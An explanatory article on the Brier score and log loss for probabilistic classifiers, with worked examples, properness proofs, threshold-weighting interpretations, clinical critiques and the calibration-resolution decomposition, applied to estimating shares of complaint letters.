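# The Brier score for probabilistic classifiers and its effect on the variance of estimates

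## What is a Brier score, and what are a classifier's probabilities used for?

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated for each event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who was always certain and right to 1 for one who was always certain and wrong. Glenn Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the measure in 1950 for rain forecasts. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train and evaluate models that output probabilities.

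A probabilistic classifier sorts items into two classes, positive and negative, by giving each item a probability of being positive instead of a yes or no. Suppose a city council receives a million letters and wants to know about the complaints among them. The classifier's inputs are each letter's features, which are measurable properties such as its words, its length or the sender's district. A letter's label is its true class, 1 for a complaint and 0 for anything else. Someone has to read a letter to establish its label, so most of the million have none.

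The training data are the letters for which the council has both features and labels. A fitting procedure uses them to find which features go with which label. The test data are the letters to which the council then applies the finished classifier. Engineers often use "test data" for items whose labels they have but hold back to score the classifier afterwards. Researchers who estimate population figures mostly use the term for items that have only features and whose labels they want to learn about.

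### The score on five letters

Say that the classifier has assessed five letters and a clerk has then read them.

| Letter | Predicted probability of a complaint | Outcome | Squared difference | Minus log of the probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.916 |
| D | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.105 |
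| Mean | | | 0.182 | 0.511 |

Write hᵢ for the predicted probability of item i, yᵢ for its outcome and n for the number of items. Then

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − yᵢ)²

which comes to 0.91/5 = 0.182 here. Letters C and D, on which the classifier leaned the wrong way, contribute 0.85 of the 0.91. For comparison, a classifier that gave every letter a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever the letters turned out to be, and one that gave every letter 0.6, the actual share of complaints among the five, would score 0.24.

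The original formula differs slightly from this one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, allowed any number of classes and summed the squared differences over all of them before averaging over occasions. With two classes, every error counts twice, because a forecaster who is off by 0.3 on "rain" is also off by 0.3 on "no rain". The original score runs from 0 to 2 and is double today's binary value, so the five letters would get 0.364. Brier's example was ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who always said 0.3 would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale.

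Brier worried about forecasters exploiting the marking schemes of the day, under which they could often get a better mark by stating something other than what they believed. He argued that the new score did not reward this, a property that statisticians now call properness. The score had already been used for several months to verify experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts by members of the Weather Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section. Some forecasters objected, and Brier attributed part of the criticism to their disillusionment at finding how seldom they could forecast rain with much confidence.

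Both versions are still in use. By default, the *brier_score_loss* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, halves the score for two classes and keeps Brier's 0-to-2 range for three or more. One setting switches between the versions, and the four predictions in the function's documentation score 0.0375 with halving and 0.075 without it. Anyone comparing published scores has to check for this factor of two first.

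The last column of the table gives the other common measure, log loss, also known as cross-entropy. It starts from the probability that the classifier gave to what actually happened. For letter D, a complaint, that is 0.3. For letter C, which was not a complaint, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Log loss is the mean of minus the natural logarithm of these probabilities:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln hᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − hᵢ)]

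The log loss for the five letters is 0.511, against 0.693 for a classifier that always gives a probability of 0.5. Logistic regression and neural networks are commonly trained by minimising log loss. It differs from the Brier score mainly on confident mistakes. If the classifier had given letter D a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, the squared difference would have been 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log term, which has no maximum, would have been 4.6.

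### Deciding about one letter

The council can use these probabilities to decide what to do with each letter, such as whether to send it to the complaints desk. Scikit-learn's user guide, *Metrics and scoring*, distinguishes this decision from prediction. For example, a forecast gives the probability of rain, and somebody uses it to decide whether to take an umbrella. People usually decide by setting a threshold and treating every item with a probability above it as positive.

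Two rates measure how well that works. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that are flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, the council flags letters A, B and C. These include two of the three complaints and one of the two other letters, so the rates are 2/3 and 1/2. If the council lowers the threshold to 0.2, it also flags letter D, which is a complaint. The true positive rate rises to 1 and the false positive rate stays at 1/2.

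Every threshold gives one such pair of rates. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all thresholds. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen negative. The five letters give six pairs of a complaint and a non-complaint, and the classifier ranks five of them correctly, with only D wrongly below C. The AUC is therefore 5/6, about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

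AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the classifier halved all five of its probabilities, the AUC would still be 5/6, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.182 to 0.296. The Brier score also reflects calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the actual outcomes.

### Estimating a share among a million

The council may only want to know what share of the million letters are complaints and whether that share is rising, not how any particular letter is classified. This is a common aim. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, observed that social scientists want to generalise about the population, for instance to the proportion of documents in a category, whereas computer scientists had mostly optimised their methods for classifying individual documents. Similarly, according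 to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which set out a competition in estimating such proportions, most people who classify the sentiment of tweets do not care about the true class of any single tweet.

For example, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (Saad and Ting, 2026) counted tell-tale words such as "delve" in 207,111 astronomy papers and estimated that 54% of 2025 papers had a language-model trace. Only 0.81% of that year's papers disclosed using a language model. The 54% describes the papers as a group and doesn't show which ones have the trace. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews at AI conferences, estimated the share of AI-modified text directly from word frequencies in the whole collection instead of classifying each review, because detectors of AI-written text perform unstably.

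There are two obvious ways to estimate a share with a probabilistic classifier. Averaging the probabilities for the five letters gives 0.54, while the true share is 0.6. Counting the letters above the threshold gives three out of five, which is exactly right only because the classifier's two errors, a false alarm on C and a miss on D, cancel out.

### Bias, variance and standard error

An estimate can go wrong in two ways, which are easiest to see without a classifier. Suppose 20% of the million letters are complaints. A clerk who does not know this reads 100 letters drawn at random and reports the share that are complaints. One sample might give 17% and another 24%.

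The bias of an estimate is its average over all possible draws minus the true value. The clerk's estimates average 20%, so the bias is zero. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, here 0.2 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.0016. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.04 or four percentage points, and about three in four draws give an estimate between 16% and 24%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of letters read, so reducing it to 0.4 points takes 10,000 letters.

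Suppose the clerk overlooks one complaint in ten. The estimates then average 18%, a bias of minus two points, and reading more letters doesn't reduce it. With 100 letters, the bias is half the standard error and nobody would notice it. With 10,000 letters, it is five times the standard error, so the council's estimate is precise but wrong. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so whether to focus on reducing variance or bias depends on how much data there is.

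Saad and Ting report a statistical margin of eight points either way on their 54% estimate. The figure could also be up to 26 points higher, depending on what they assume about how often astronomers would use the tell-tale words today if language models did not exist. Studying more papers would not resolve this second uncertainty.

Classifiers introduce their own bias. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) traces the bias of simple counting to the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives. In *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) warn that counting classified documents can give more biased proportions even as the percentage of documents classified correctly rises. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 letters are complaints. One classifier misses 100 complaints and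 wrongly flags 100 other letters, so it classifies 80% of the letters correctly and its count of 200 is exact. A second classifier catches every complaint and wrongly flags 100 other letters, so it classifies 90% correctly but counts 300 complaints.

### Is a more accurate classifier worth the effort?

A classifier that is less accurate on single items can still give an accurate share. In *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2021) asks why anyone who needs only the share should use a more accurate classifier ("quantifier" is his word for a method that estimates a share). If the predictions are statistically independent of the labels, nobody can recover the share from them. If every prediction is right, counting them gives the share. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and researchers disagree about how much accuracy matters there. One earlier author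 whom Tasche quotes thought that estimating a share was intuitively easier than classifying items, since no particular item has to be classified correctly and the two kinds of error can balance. Tasche also cites a simulation study in which a more accurate classifier gave much shorter confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) for the share.

The balancing argument holds for only one mix of letters. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05 flags 20% of the letters when 20% are complaints, so its errors cancel. If complaints rise to 40%, it flags only 35%. An analyst who knows the two rates can correct this bias by scaling the 15-point rise in flagged letters up to the 20-point rise in complaints, but this also multiplies every random fluctuation by 4/3. The correction therefore removes the bias but increases the variance, and the increase is larger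 for a worse classifier.

How much this matters also depends on the number of items. Over a million letters, the standard error may be negligible even with a mediocre classifier. It will not be negligible if the council wants the share for each district in each month and has only a hundred letters for each estimate. Collecting more letters may then be impossible, so the council would need a more accurate classifier to get a steadier estimate.

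## Why do the Brier score and log loss reward honest probabilities?

Brier argued that his score rewards honesty. Whether a score does so depends on its average over many forecasts, because a single outcome reveals very little. Suppose that 70% of the letters with certain features are complaints. The right probability for each of them is 0.7, but a forecast of 0.9 scores better on the seven in ten that turn out to be complaints. For the score to reward honesty, the forecast of 0.7 must do enough better on the other three to have the better average.

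Let h now stand for the true probability that a letter is a complaint, and p for the probability that the classifier gives it. "True" is relative to the features: h is the share of complaints among all letters with the same features, and a clerk who also knows the sender would have a different h. A loss L(p, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast p and an outcome y. Its expected value is

h · L(p, 1) + (1 − h) · L(p, 0)

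A loss is proper if, for every h, no forecast has a lower expected loss than p = h. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; usually cited in its 2007 journal version) defines the same property for rewards instead of losses. It traces the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea back to at least Good in 1952.

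### Two short proofs

For the Brier score, the loss is (1 − p)² if the letter is a complaint and p² if it is not. The expected loss is therefore

h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p² = p² − 2hp + h = (p − h)² + h(1 − h)

The forecast p appears only in the term (p − h)², which is zero when p = h and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecast that is off by e adds e² to the expected score, whatever the true probability is. An error of 0.1 in either direction therefore adds 0.01, whether the event is rare or has a 50% chance.

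For log loss, the expected value is −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p). Adding and subtracting the same expression with h in place of p splits it into

Kullback-Leibler divergence: h ln(h/p) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − p))

plus

Shannon entropy: −h ln h − (1 − h) ln(1 − h)

The entropy doesn't contain p. To see that the divergence is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Applied to p/h and (1 − p)/(1 − h), it gives

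h ln(p/h) + (1 − h) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ (p − h) + (h − p) = 0

The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It is zero only when p = h, so log loss is also strictly proper.

The table shows the expected losses for letters with h = 0.7, along with two measures that don't pass the test.

| Forecast p | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate at threshold 0.5 |
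|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.795 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Even the honest forecast has a Brier score of 0.21 here, because the forecaster cannot reduce the h(1 − h) term. Hoessly simulated how this affects comparisons between populations. In a simulation based on a model of osteoporosis, which 7% of people in the survey data had, forecasts that were all about 0.1 too high had a median Brier score of 0.064. In another, based on a model of smoking, where 26% of people smoked, perfect forecasts scored worse, at 0.168. Properness guarantees that the honest forecast has the best expected score only among forecasts of the same events.

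Both proofs follow the same general recipe. For a fixed forecast p, the expected loss is a straight line in h, running from L(p, 0) at h = 0 to L(p, 1) at h = 1. The honest forecaster's expected loss is a curve that bends downwards, h(1 − h) for the Brier score and the entropy for log loss. The line for a forecast p touches this curve at h = p and lies above it everywhere else. The tangent lines of any curve that bends downwards in this way define a strictly proper loss, so there are infinitely many such losses. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it for outcomes of any kind in 2007.

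### Absolute error and accuracy

Unlike the Brier score, the average absolute difference |p − y| does not reward honest probabilities. If h is the forecaster's honest probability, the expected value of |p − y| is h(1 − p) + (1 − h)p, which is h + p(1 − 2h). This is linear in p, so the best forecast is 0 or 1 unless h = 0.5, when all forecasts do equally well. With h = 0.7, a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30, while the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42. A forecaster whose pay depended on absolute error would round every probability to 0 or 1, and a council that chose its classifier this way would pick one with exaggerated probabilities.

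Absolute error equals 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome, so scoring forecasters by that probability has the same defect. Gneiting and Raftery describe the equivalent for continuous quantities, the linear score, as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

Accuracy has a milder flaw. If the council treats every letter above 0.5 as a complaint, letters with h = 0.7 produce an error rate of 0.30 for any forecast above 0.5. Accuracy is proper because no forecast does better than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper because 0.51 and 0.99 do just as well. Even with unlimited test data, accuracy can't distinguish a classifier that gives these letters their true probabilities from one that gives them all 0.99. AUC has a similar limitation because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

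Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for binary classifiers at two of the three, where more than half of the papers used it. Fewer than 15% used a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score or log loss.

Improper measures have also caused problems in medicine. The net reclassification improvement, which measures what a new predictor adds to a risk model, spread quickly after its introduction in 2008 (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*). Hilden and Gerds later showed that making a model's probabilities worse could improve its score on this measure.

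Rescaling a proper score can stop it from rewarding honest probabilities. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a classifier's Brier score to the score of always forecasting the base rate. Because the base rate's score also depends on the outcomes, forecasters can sometimes improve their expected skill score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper for this reason, although Murphy showed in 1973 that the improvement in the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

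### Both scores are averages over decisions

The true probabilities minimize the expected value of every strictly proper loss, but these losses can differ in which of two wrong forecasts they penalize more. The easiest way to understand this difference is to look at decisions based on the forecasts.

Suppose the council sends a letter to the complaints desk whenever p exceeds a threshold c. Let the loss be c for sending a letter that is not a complaint and 1 − c for failing to send one that is. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1. If the letter is a complaint with probability h, the expected loss is (1 − h)c for sending it and h(1 − c) for not sending it. Sending it therefore has the smaller expected loss exactly when h is greater than c, which makes c the best threshold. A threshold of 0.05 means that a missed complaint is 19 times as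 bad as a false alarm.

Now add up these costs over all possible thresholds. A letter that is not a complaint causes a false alarm at every threshold below p, which costs

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2

A complaint goes unnoticed at every threshold from p upwards, which costs

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2

These are half the squared differences, so the Brier score is twice the average cost of the decisions when every threshold between 0 and 1 counts equally. Letter D from the earlier example was a complaint that was given a probability of 0.3. The council would have missed it at every threshold from 0.3 up, so it contributes 2 × 0.7²/2 = 0.49.

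If each threshold instead has the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the false alarms add up to

∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p)

and the missed complaints to

∫ₚ¹ 1/c dc = −ln p

which is log loss. Flores and colleagues credit the integral form to Shuford and co-authors in 1966 and its reading in terms of decisions to Schervish in 1989. (They state the Brier result without the factor of 2, which makes no difference to rankings. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, include it.) Schervish's theorem, as Gneiting and Raftery give it, is that essentially every proper loss for two classes is an average of this sort, and that it is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Accuracy puts all its weight on the single threshold 0.5.

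The theorem also shows why honest probabilities minimize the expected loss. At a threshold c between p and h, the forecast leads to the wrong decision, which has an expected loss |h − c| higher than the right one. At any other threshold, the forecast leads to the same decision as the true probability. Integrating 2|h − c| over the thresholds between p and h gives (p − h)², the excess loss from the first proof. With the other weight, the integral gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

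The two scores differ in how heavily they weight extreme thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2. Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5, about 100 to 0.01 and about 1,000 to 0.001. Thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 make up less than 1% of the total weight under the Brier score, but under log loss they carry about as much weight as all thresholds between 0.5 and 0.91.

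If the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.491, the error adds 0.00008 to the expected Brier score and 0.00016 to the expected log loss. If the true probability is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.001, the forecast is again 0.009 too low and adds the same 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, but it adds 0.014 to the expected log loss, nearly ninety times as much as before. Forecasting 1 in 1,000 for something that happens 1 time in 100 is a serious error for an insurer, but it barely raises the Brier score. This difference in weighting also affects how a model learns from its errors in training.

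### Rare events

Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains a threat of violence, and the council is choosing between two useless classifiers, one that gives every letter a probability of 0 and one that gives every letter 0.03.

| Forecast for every letter | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | infinite |
| 0.001 (true) | 0.00100 | 0.0079 |
| 0.03 | 0.00184 | 0.034 |

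The forecast of 0 beats the forecast of 0.03 on the Brier score and scores only a millionth worse than the true probability. The published version of Hoessly's *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2026) gives a less extreme case. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score (0.1) than a forecast of 25% (0.1125), although many people would call 25% the better forecast because it allows for the event.

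Which of the two forecasts is better for the council depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to check a harmless letter. If it is 2,000 times as bad, staff should check any letter whose probability of being a threat is above a threshold of about 0.0005. With a forecast of 0, they check nothing and miss one threat per 1,000 letters, for a loss of 2,000. With 0.03, they check everything, for a loss of 999. If a missed threat is only 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01 and the forecast of 0 is better, with a loss of 99 compared with 999. The forecast of 0 leads to wrong decisions only at thresholds below 0.001, which are a thousandth of the range, while 0.03 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.001 and 0.03. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so the forecast of 0 gets the better score.

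A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research organisation, notes that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when missing it has serious consequences, as with fog at airports. It adds that squared-error scores penalise over-forecasting harshly. That harsh penalty is as much a reason to act at a low probability as to use a different score. An airport given an honest forecast of 2% can close a runway at 2%. If the forecaster inflates the figure to 30%, other users, who have different thresholds, can't use it.

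Log loss makes a forecast of 0 infinitely bad if the event happens, which has drawbacks. A classifier with excellent probabilities for 999,999 letters has an infinite log loss if it gives one complaint a probability of 0. It also has an infinite log loss if that probability of 0 was right and a clerk mislabelled the letter as a complaint. Log loss also doesn't penalise the forecast if the event is missing from the test set. A test set of 500 letters has a 61% chance of containing no threats, and then a forecast of 0 has a log loss of 0, the best possible.

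### Is log loss the only right choice?

In *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, Benedetti (2010) showed that only the logarithmic score is additive, strictly proper and local. A local score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. He also showed that, for forecasts of a single event, the Brier score is equivalent to a second-order approximation of the logarithmic score. Such approximations are accurate for small errors at middling probabilities and inaccurate near 0 and 1.

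The importance of this depends on locality, the requirement that a score depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With three classes, locality rules out the Brier score. Suppose the true class got a probability of 0.5. In Brier's original formula, the loss is 0.375 if the other two classes got 0.25 each and 0.5 if one of them got all the rest, so it depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability between outcomes that did not happen. With two classes, the probability given to the actual outcome fixes the other one, so every score is local. Locality then matters only if one treats a whole batch of letters as a single forecast of a sequence of outcomes. The probability of the sequence is a product, which the logarithm turns into a sum.

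Not everyone accepts locality. Gneiting and Raftery report that Bernardo proved a similar result for continuous quantities in 1979, and they call his case for locality "subject to debate". Atmospheric scientists have preferred scores that give credit for near misses, such as a forecast of 19 degrees when the temperature turns out to be 20.

### Do equal weights fit any real decision?

Assel and colleagues object to the Brier score on clinical grounds. Their example is a surgeon who must decide whether to remove lymph nodes to which a cancer may have spread. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients, missing it is far worse than removing the nodes unnecessarily, and two tests are available. They compare Brier scores with net benefit, a measure from decision analysis that equals the share of patients who are true positives minus c/(1 − c) times the share who are false positives, where c is the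 threshold probability at which a patient would opt for treatment. A higher net benefit is better.

| Strategy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious test | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

On the Brier score, the sensitive test does much worse than the cautious one, and treating everyone does worst. For patients who would want treatment at a 5% risk, the order is almost the reverse. The calculation treats each test's yes or no as a probability of 1 or 0, which may seem unfair, so Assel and colleagues repeated it with the actual risk of disease after each result. The gap shrinks, but the cautious test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

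The threshold representation shows why the reversal occurs. The cautious test produces false positives in 4% of all patients and false negatives in 10%, while the sensitive test produces them in 40% and 1%. If a false positive has a loss of c and a false negative a loss of 1 − c, the sensitive test has the lower expected loss at every threshold c below 0.2, and the cautious test does at every threshold above it. Weighting all thresholds equally puts 80% of the weight on those above 0.2, which no surgeon in this example would use.

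The criticism is right about the example, and Assel and colleagues limit it to such cases. They do not argue against the Brier score as an overall measure of prediction quality, and they have used it themselves in the early stages of developing models. They also concede that net benefit requires a subjective choice of a range of thresholds, though they consider this unavoidable.

The main replies keep the averaging but change the weights. Zhu and colleagues replace the equal weights with a curve that peaks where most patients' thresholds lie. In one of their simulations, two models have the same AUC of 0.831 and the same ordinary Brier score. With weights that peak at a threshold of 0.2, the scores become 0.096 and 0.073, and the second model is clearly better for patients who fear a missed disease. Zhu and colleagues also point out that net benefit can miss distorted probabilities. When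 they push the better model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, its net benefit at a threshold of 0.3 stays at 0.384, because no patient crosses that threshold. The weighted score does get worse, because it gives some weight to every threshold. Using a single threshold also assumes that all patients weigh the risks alike, but a young patient may want surgery at a 10% risk and an old one only at 20%.

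Flores and colleagues instead limit the score to a range of thresholds. The user names the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, moves every forecast outside this range to the nearest end, computes the Brier score of the result, and subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment. They tested this bounded score on breast cancer data, for the decision of whom to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen, where guidelines suggest risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. A model they tuned to a threshold of 2% had a much worse ordinary Brier score than the untuned one (0.0415 against 0.0263), but a better bounded score over the range that matters to doctors (0.00055 against 0.00066). The bounded score is proper but no longer strictly proper. With a range of 5% to 20%, forecasts of 30% and 90% count as the same forecast, so a model that scores well may still give patients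 badly wrong probabilities.

These proposals mostly settle the dispute, since at any one threshold net benefit and decision cost are the same quantity on different scales. The remaining choice of weights depends on the user. A hospital that knows its thresholds should weight them accordingly, though Hoessly recommends reporting measures of clinical utility and calibration beside the Brier score either way. Someone who publishes probabilities for many unknown users has less reason to depart from equal weights. An analyst who only wants to know the share of complaints among a million letters makes no decision about any single letter, so the analyst has to choose between scores on grounds other than thresholds.

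## What does a Brier score consist of?

Part of a Brier score comes from predicted probabilities that don't match how often complaints occur, which an analyst can usually correct with some labelled letters. The rest comes from how poorly the classifier separates complaints from other letters, which adjusting its probabilities can't fix.

Take 1,000 letters, of which 200 are complaints, and a classifier that uses only two probabilities.

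| Probability given | Letters | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 0.1 |

In the upper row, each complaint contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and each other letter 0.6² = 0.36. In the lower row, each complaint contributes 0.81 and each other letter 0.01. The contributions of all the letters add up to 120, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.12.

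### Calibration error and refinement error

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper already split the expected loss of a forecast p into (p − h)² + h(1 − h), where h is the true probability. The algebra works equally well for any group of letters that share a forecast, if the group's share of complaints takes the place of h. Call this share C, the calibrated probability. While h depends on everything in a letter's features, C depends only on the forecast. Averaging over all letters gives

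Brier score = calibration error + refinement error

calibration error = mean of (p − C)²

refinement error = mean of C(1 − C)

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits this split to the meteorologist Sanders (1963). In the example, p equals C in both groups, so the calibration error is zero. The refinement error is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.12, which is the whole score.

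Suppose the classifier sorts the letters into the same two groups but outputs 0.9 instead of 0.6 and 0.02 instead of 0.1. The calibration error becomes 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.08² = 0.023. The groups contain the same complaints, so the refinement error is still 0.12, and the Brier score rises to 0.143.

### Uncertainty minus resolution

The refinement error depends on the classifier and also on how hard the population is to predict. To separate these influences, let q be the base rate, which equals the average of C over all letters. The mean of C(1 − C) is q minus the mean of C², and the variance of C is the mean of C² minus q². Therefore

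refinement error = q(1 − q) − variance of C = uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is the Brier score of someone who predicts the base rate for every letter. Here that score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Resolution is the variance of the calibrated probabilities, 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04. Uncertainty minus resolution is again 0.12. Murphy published this three-part decomposition in 1973.

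The vocabulary varies between authors. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", so a higher reliability value means worse calibration. Berta and colleagues use "sharpness" for resolution, which is better when higher. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, uses "sharpness" for the refinement error, which is better when lower, and "refinement" for the variance of the forecasts.

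### The same split for log loss

Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every strictly proper score splits this way, for any finite number of classes. DeGroot and Fienberg had obtained a similar result for two classes in 1982. The general decomposition replaces the squared difference with the score's own measure of distance, and C(1 − C) with the loss of an honest forecaster. For log loss, these are the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Shannon entropy.

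| Part | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Resolution | 0.040 | 0.106 |
| Refinement error | 0.120 | 0.395 |
| Calibration error with outputs 0.6 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error with outputs 0.9 and 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.130 |
| Total with outputs 0.9 and 0.02 | 0.143 | 0.524 |

The exaggerated outputs still beat the base rate on the Brier score (0.143 against 0.160) but do worse on log loss (0.524 against 0.500). The 80 complaints with a probability of 0.02 account for 0.313 of the 0.524. An analyst comparing this classifier with a constant forecast would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two scores, although the groups are equally informative in both cases.

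### Why resolution measures information

A forecaster who gives every letter a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the council tell which letters are complaints. C is the same for all letters, so the resolution, which is the variance of C, is zero. If every forecast is 0 or 1 and correct, C is also 0 or 1, and the resolution reaches its maximum, the uncertainty. Between these extremes, the resolution grows as the groups differ more in their shares of complaints. For log loss, the resolution equals the mutual information between forecast and label, the amount by which knowing the forecast reduces the entropy of the label. Here the forecast reduces the entropy of 0.500 by 0.106, about a fifth.

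Bröcker connects this to a definition of "better informed" that doesn't involve scores. One forecaster is sufficient for another if she could add random noise to her own forecasts and get forecasts with the same statistical relation to the outcomes as the other's. He shows that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other under every strictly proper score.

Many pairs of forecasters are not ordered in this way, and for these the choice of score matters. One such pair is A, the classifier from the example, and a classifier B that gives 500 letters a probability of 0.4 and the other 500 a probability of 0. B is also perfectly calibrated, so the letters it gives a probability of 0.4 include all 200 complaints.

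| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution (Brier score) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Log loss | 0.395 | 0.337 |
| Letters flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 200, with 120 complaints | none |
| Letters flagged at a threshold of 0.05 | all 1,000 | 500, with all 200 complaints |

A council that acts only on probable complaints should choose A, and one that must not miss any should choose B. A and B have the same Brier score, but B has the better log loss because log loss puts more weight on extreme thresholds. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on how people learn to state probabilities, makes the same general point that forecasts with equal resolution can support opposite decisions.

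The refinement error has two sources. Suppose the 800 letters at 0.1 include 200 that mention a landlord, 68 of them complaints, and 600 that don't, 12 of them complaints. A classifier that gave these groups 0.34 and 0.02 would have a refinement error of 0.105 instead of 0.12. The difference of 0.015 comes from information that is in the features but not in the forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this difference the grouping term and separate it from the uncertainty that would remain even if the classifier used the features perfectly. That uncertainty is irreducible for the given features, but better features might reduce it.

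Nobody can observe the remainder directly for letters, because each letter has one label. Researchers can observe it for language models, because a model can answer the same question many times. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, study forecasts of whether a model will answer a question correctly. As with the letters, a perfect forecast of 0.7 still scores 0.21 on average against a single attempt. The paper shows that subtracting the variance of correctness across attempts from the average score leaves exactly the squared distance between the forecast and the model's true success rate.

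### What recalibration removes

Recalibration replaces each output with another number, which depends only on that output and is chosen using labelled items. Berta and colleagues prove that, for any proper loss, the refinement error is the lowest loss such a replacement can achieve, and that the best replacement is C. The calibration error is therefore the loss that perfect recalibration removes. In the example, changing 0.9 back to 0.6 and 0.02 back to 0.1 lowers the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.12. Berta and colleagues use this result to decide when to stop training a model.

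Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* applies the same idea by computing three Brier scores, for the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate. Here they are 0.143, 0.12 and 0.16. The calibration error is the original score minus the recalibrated score, the resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and the uncertainty is the base-rate score. The method needs no formula specific to the Brier score, so it works for other scores too.

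Recalibration can't recover the grouping term, because no function of the output can separate the landlord letters from the other 600 once they all have the same output.

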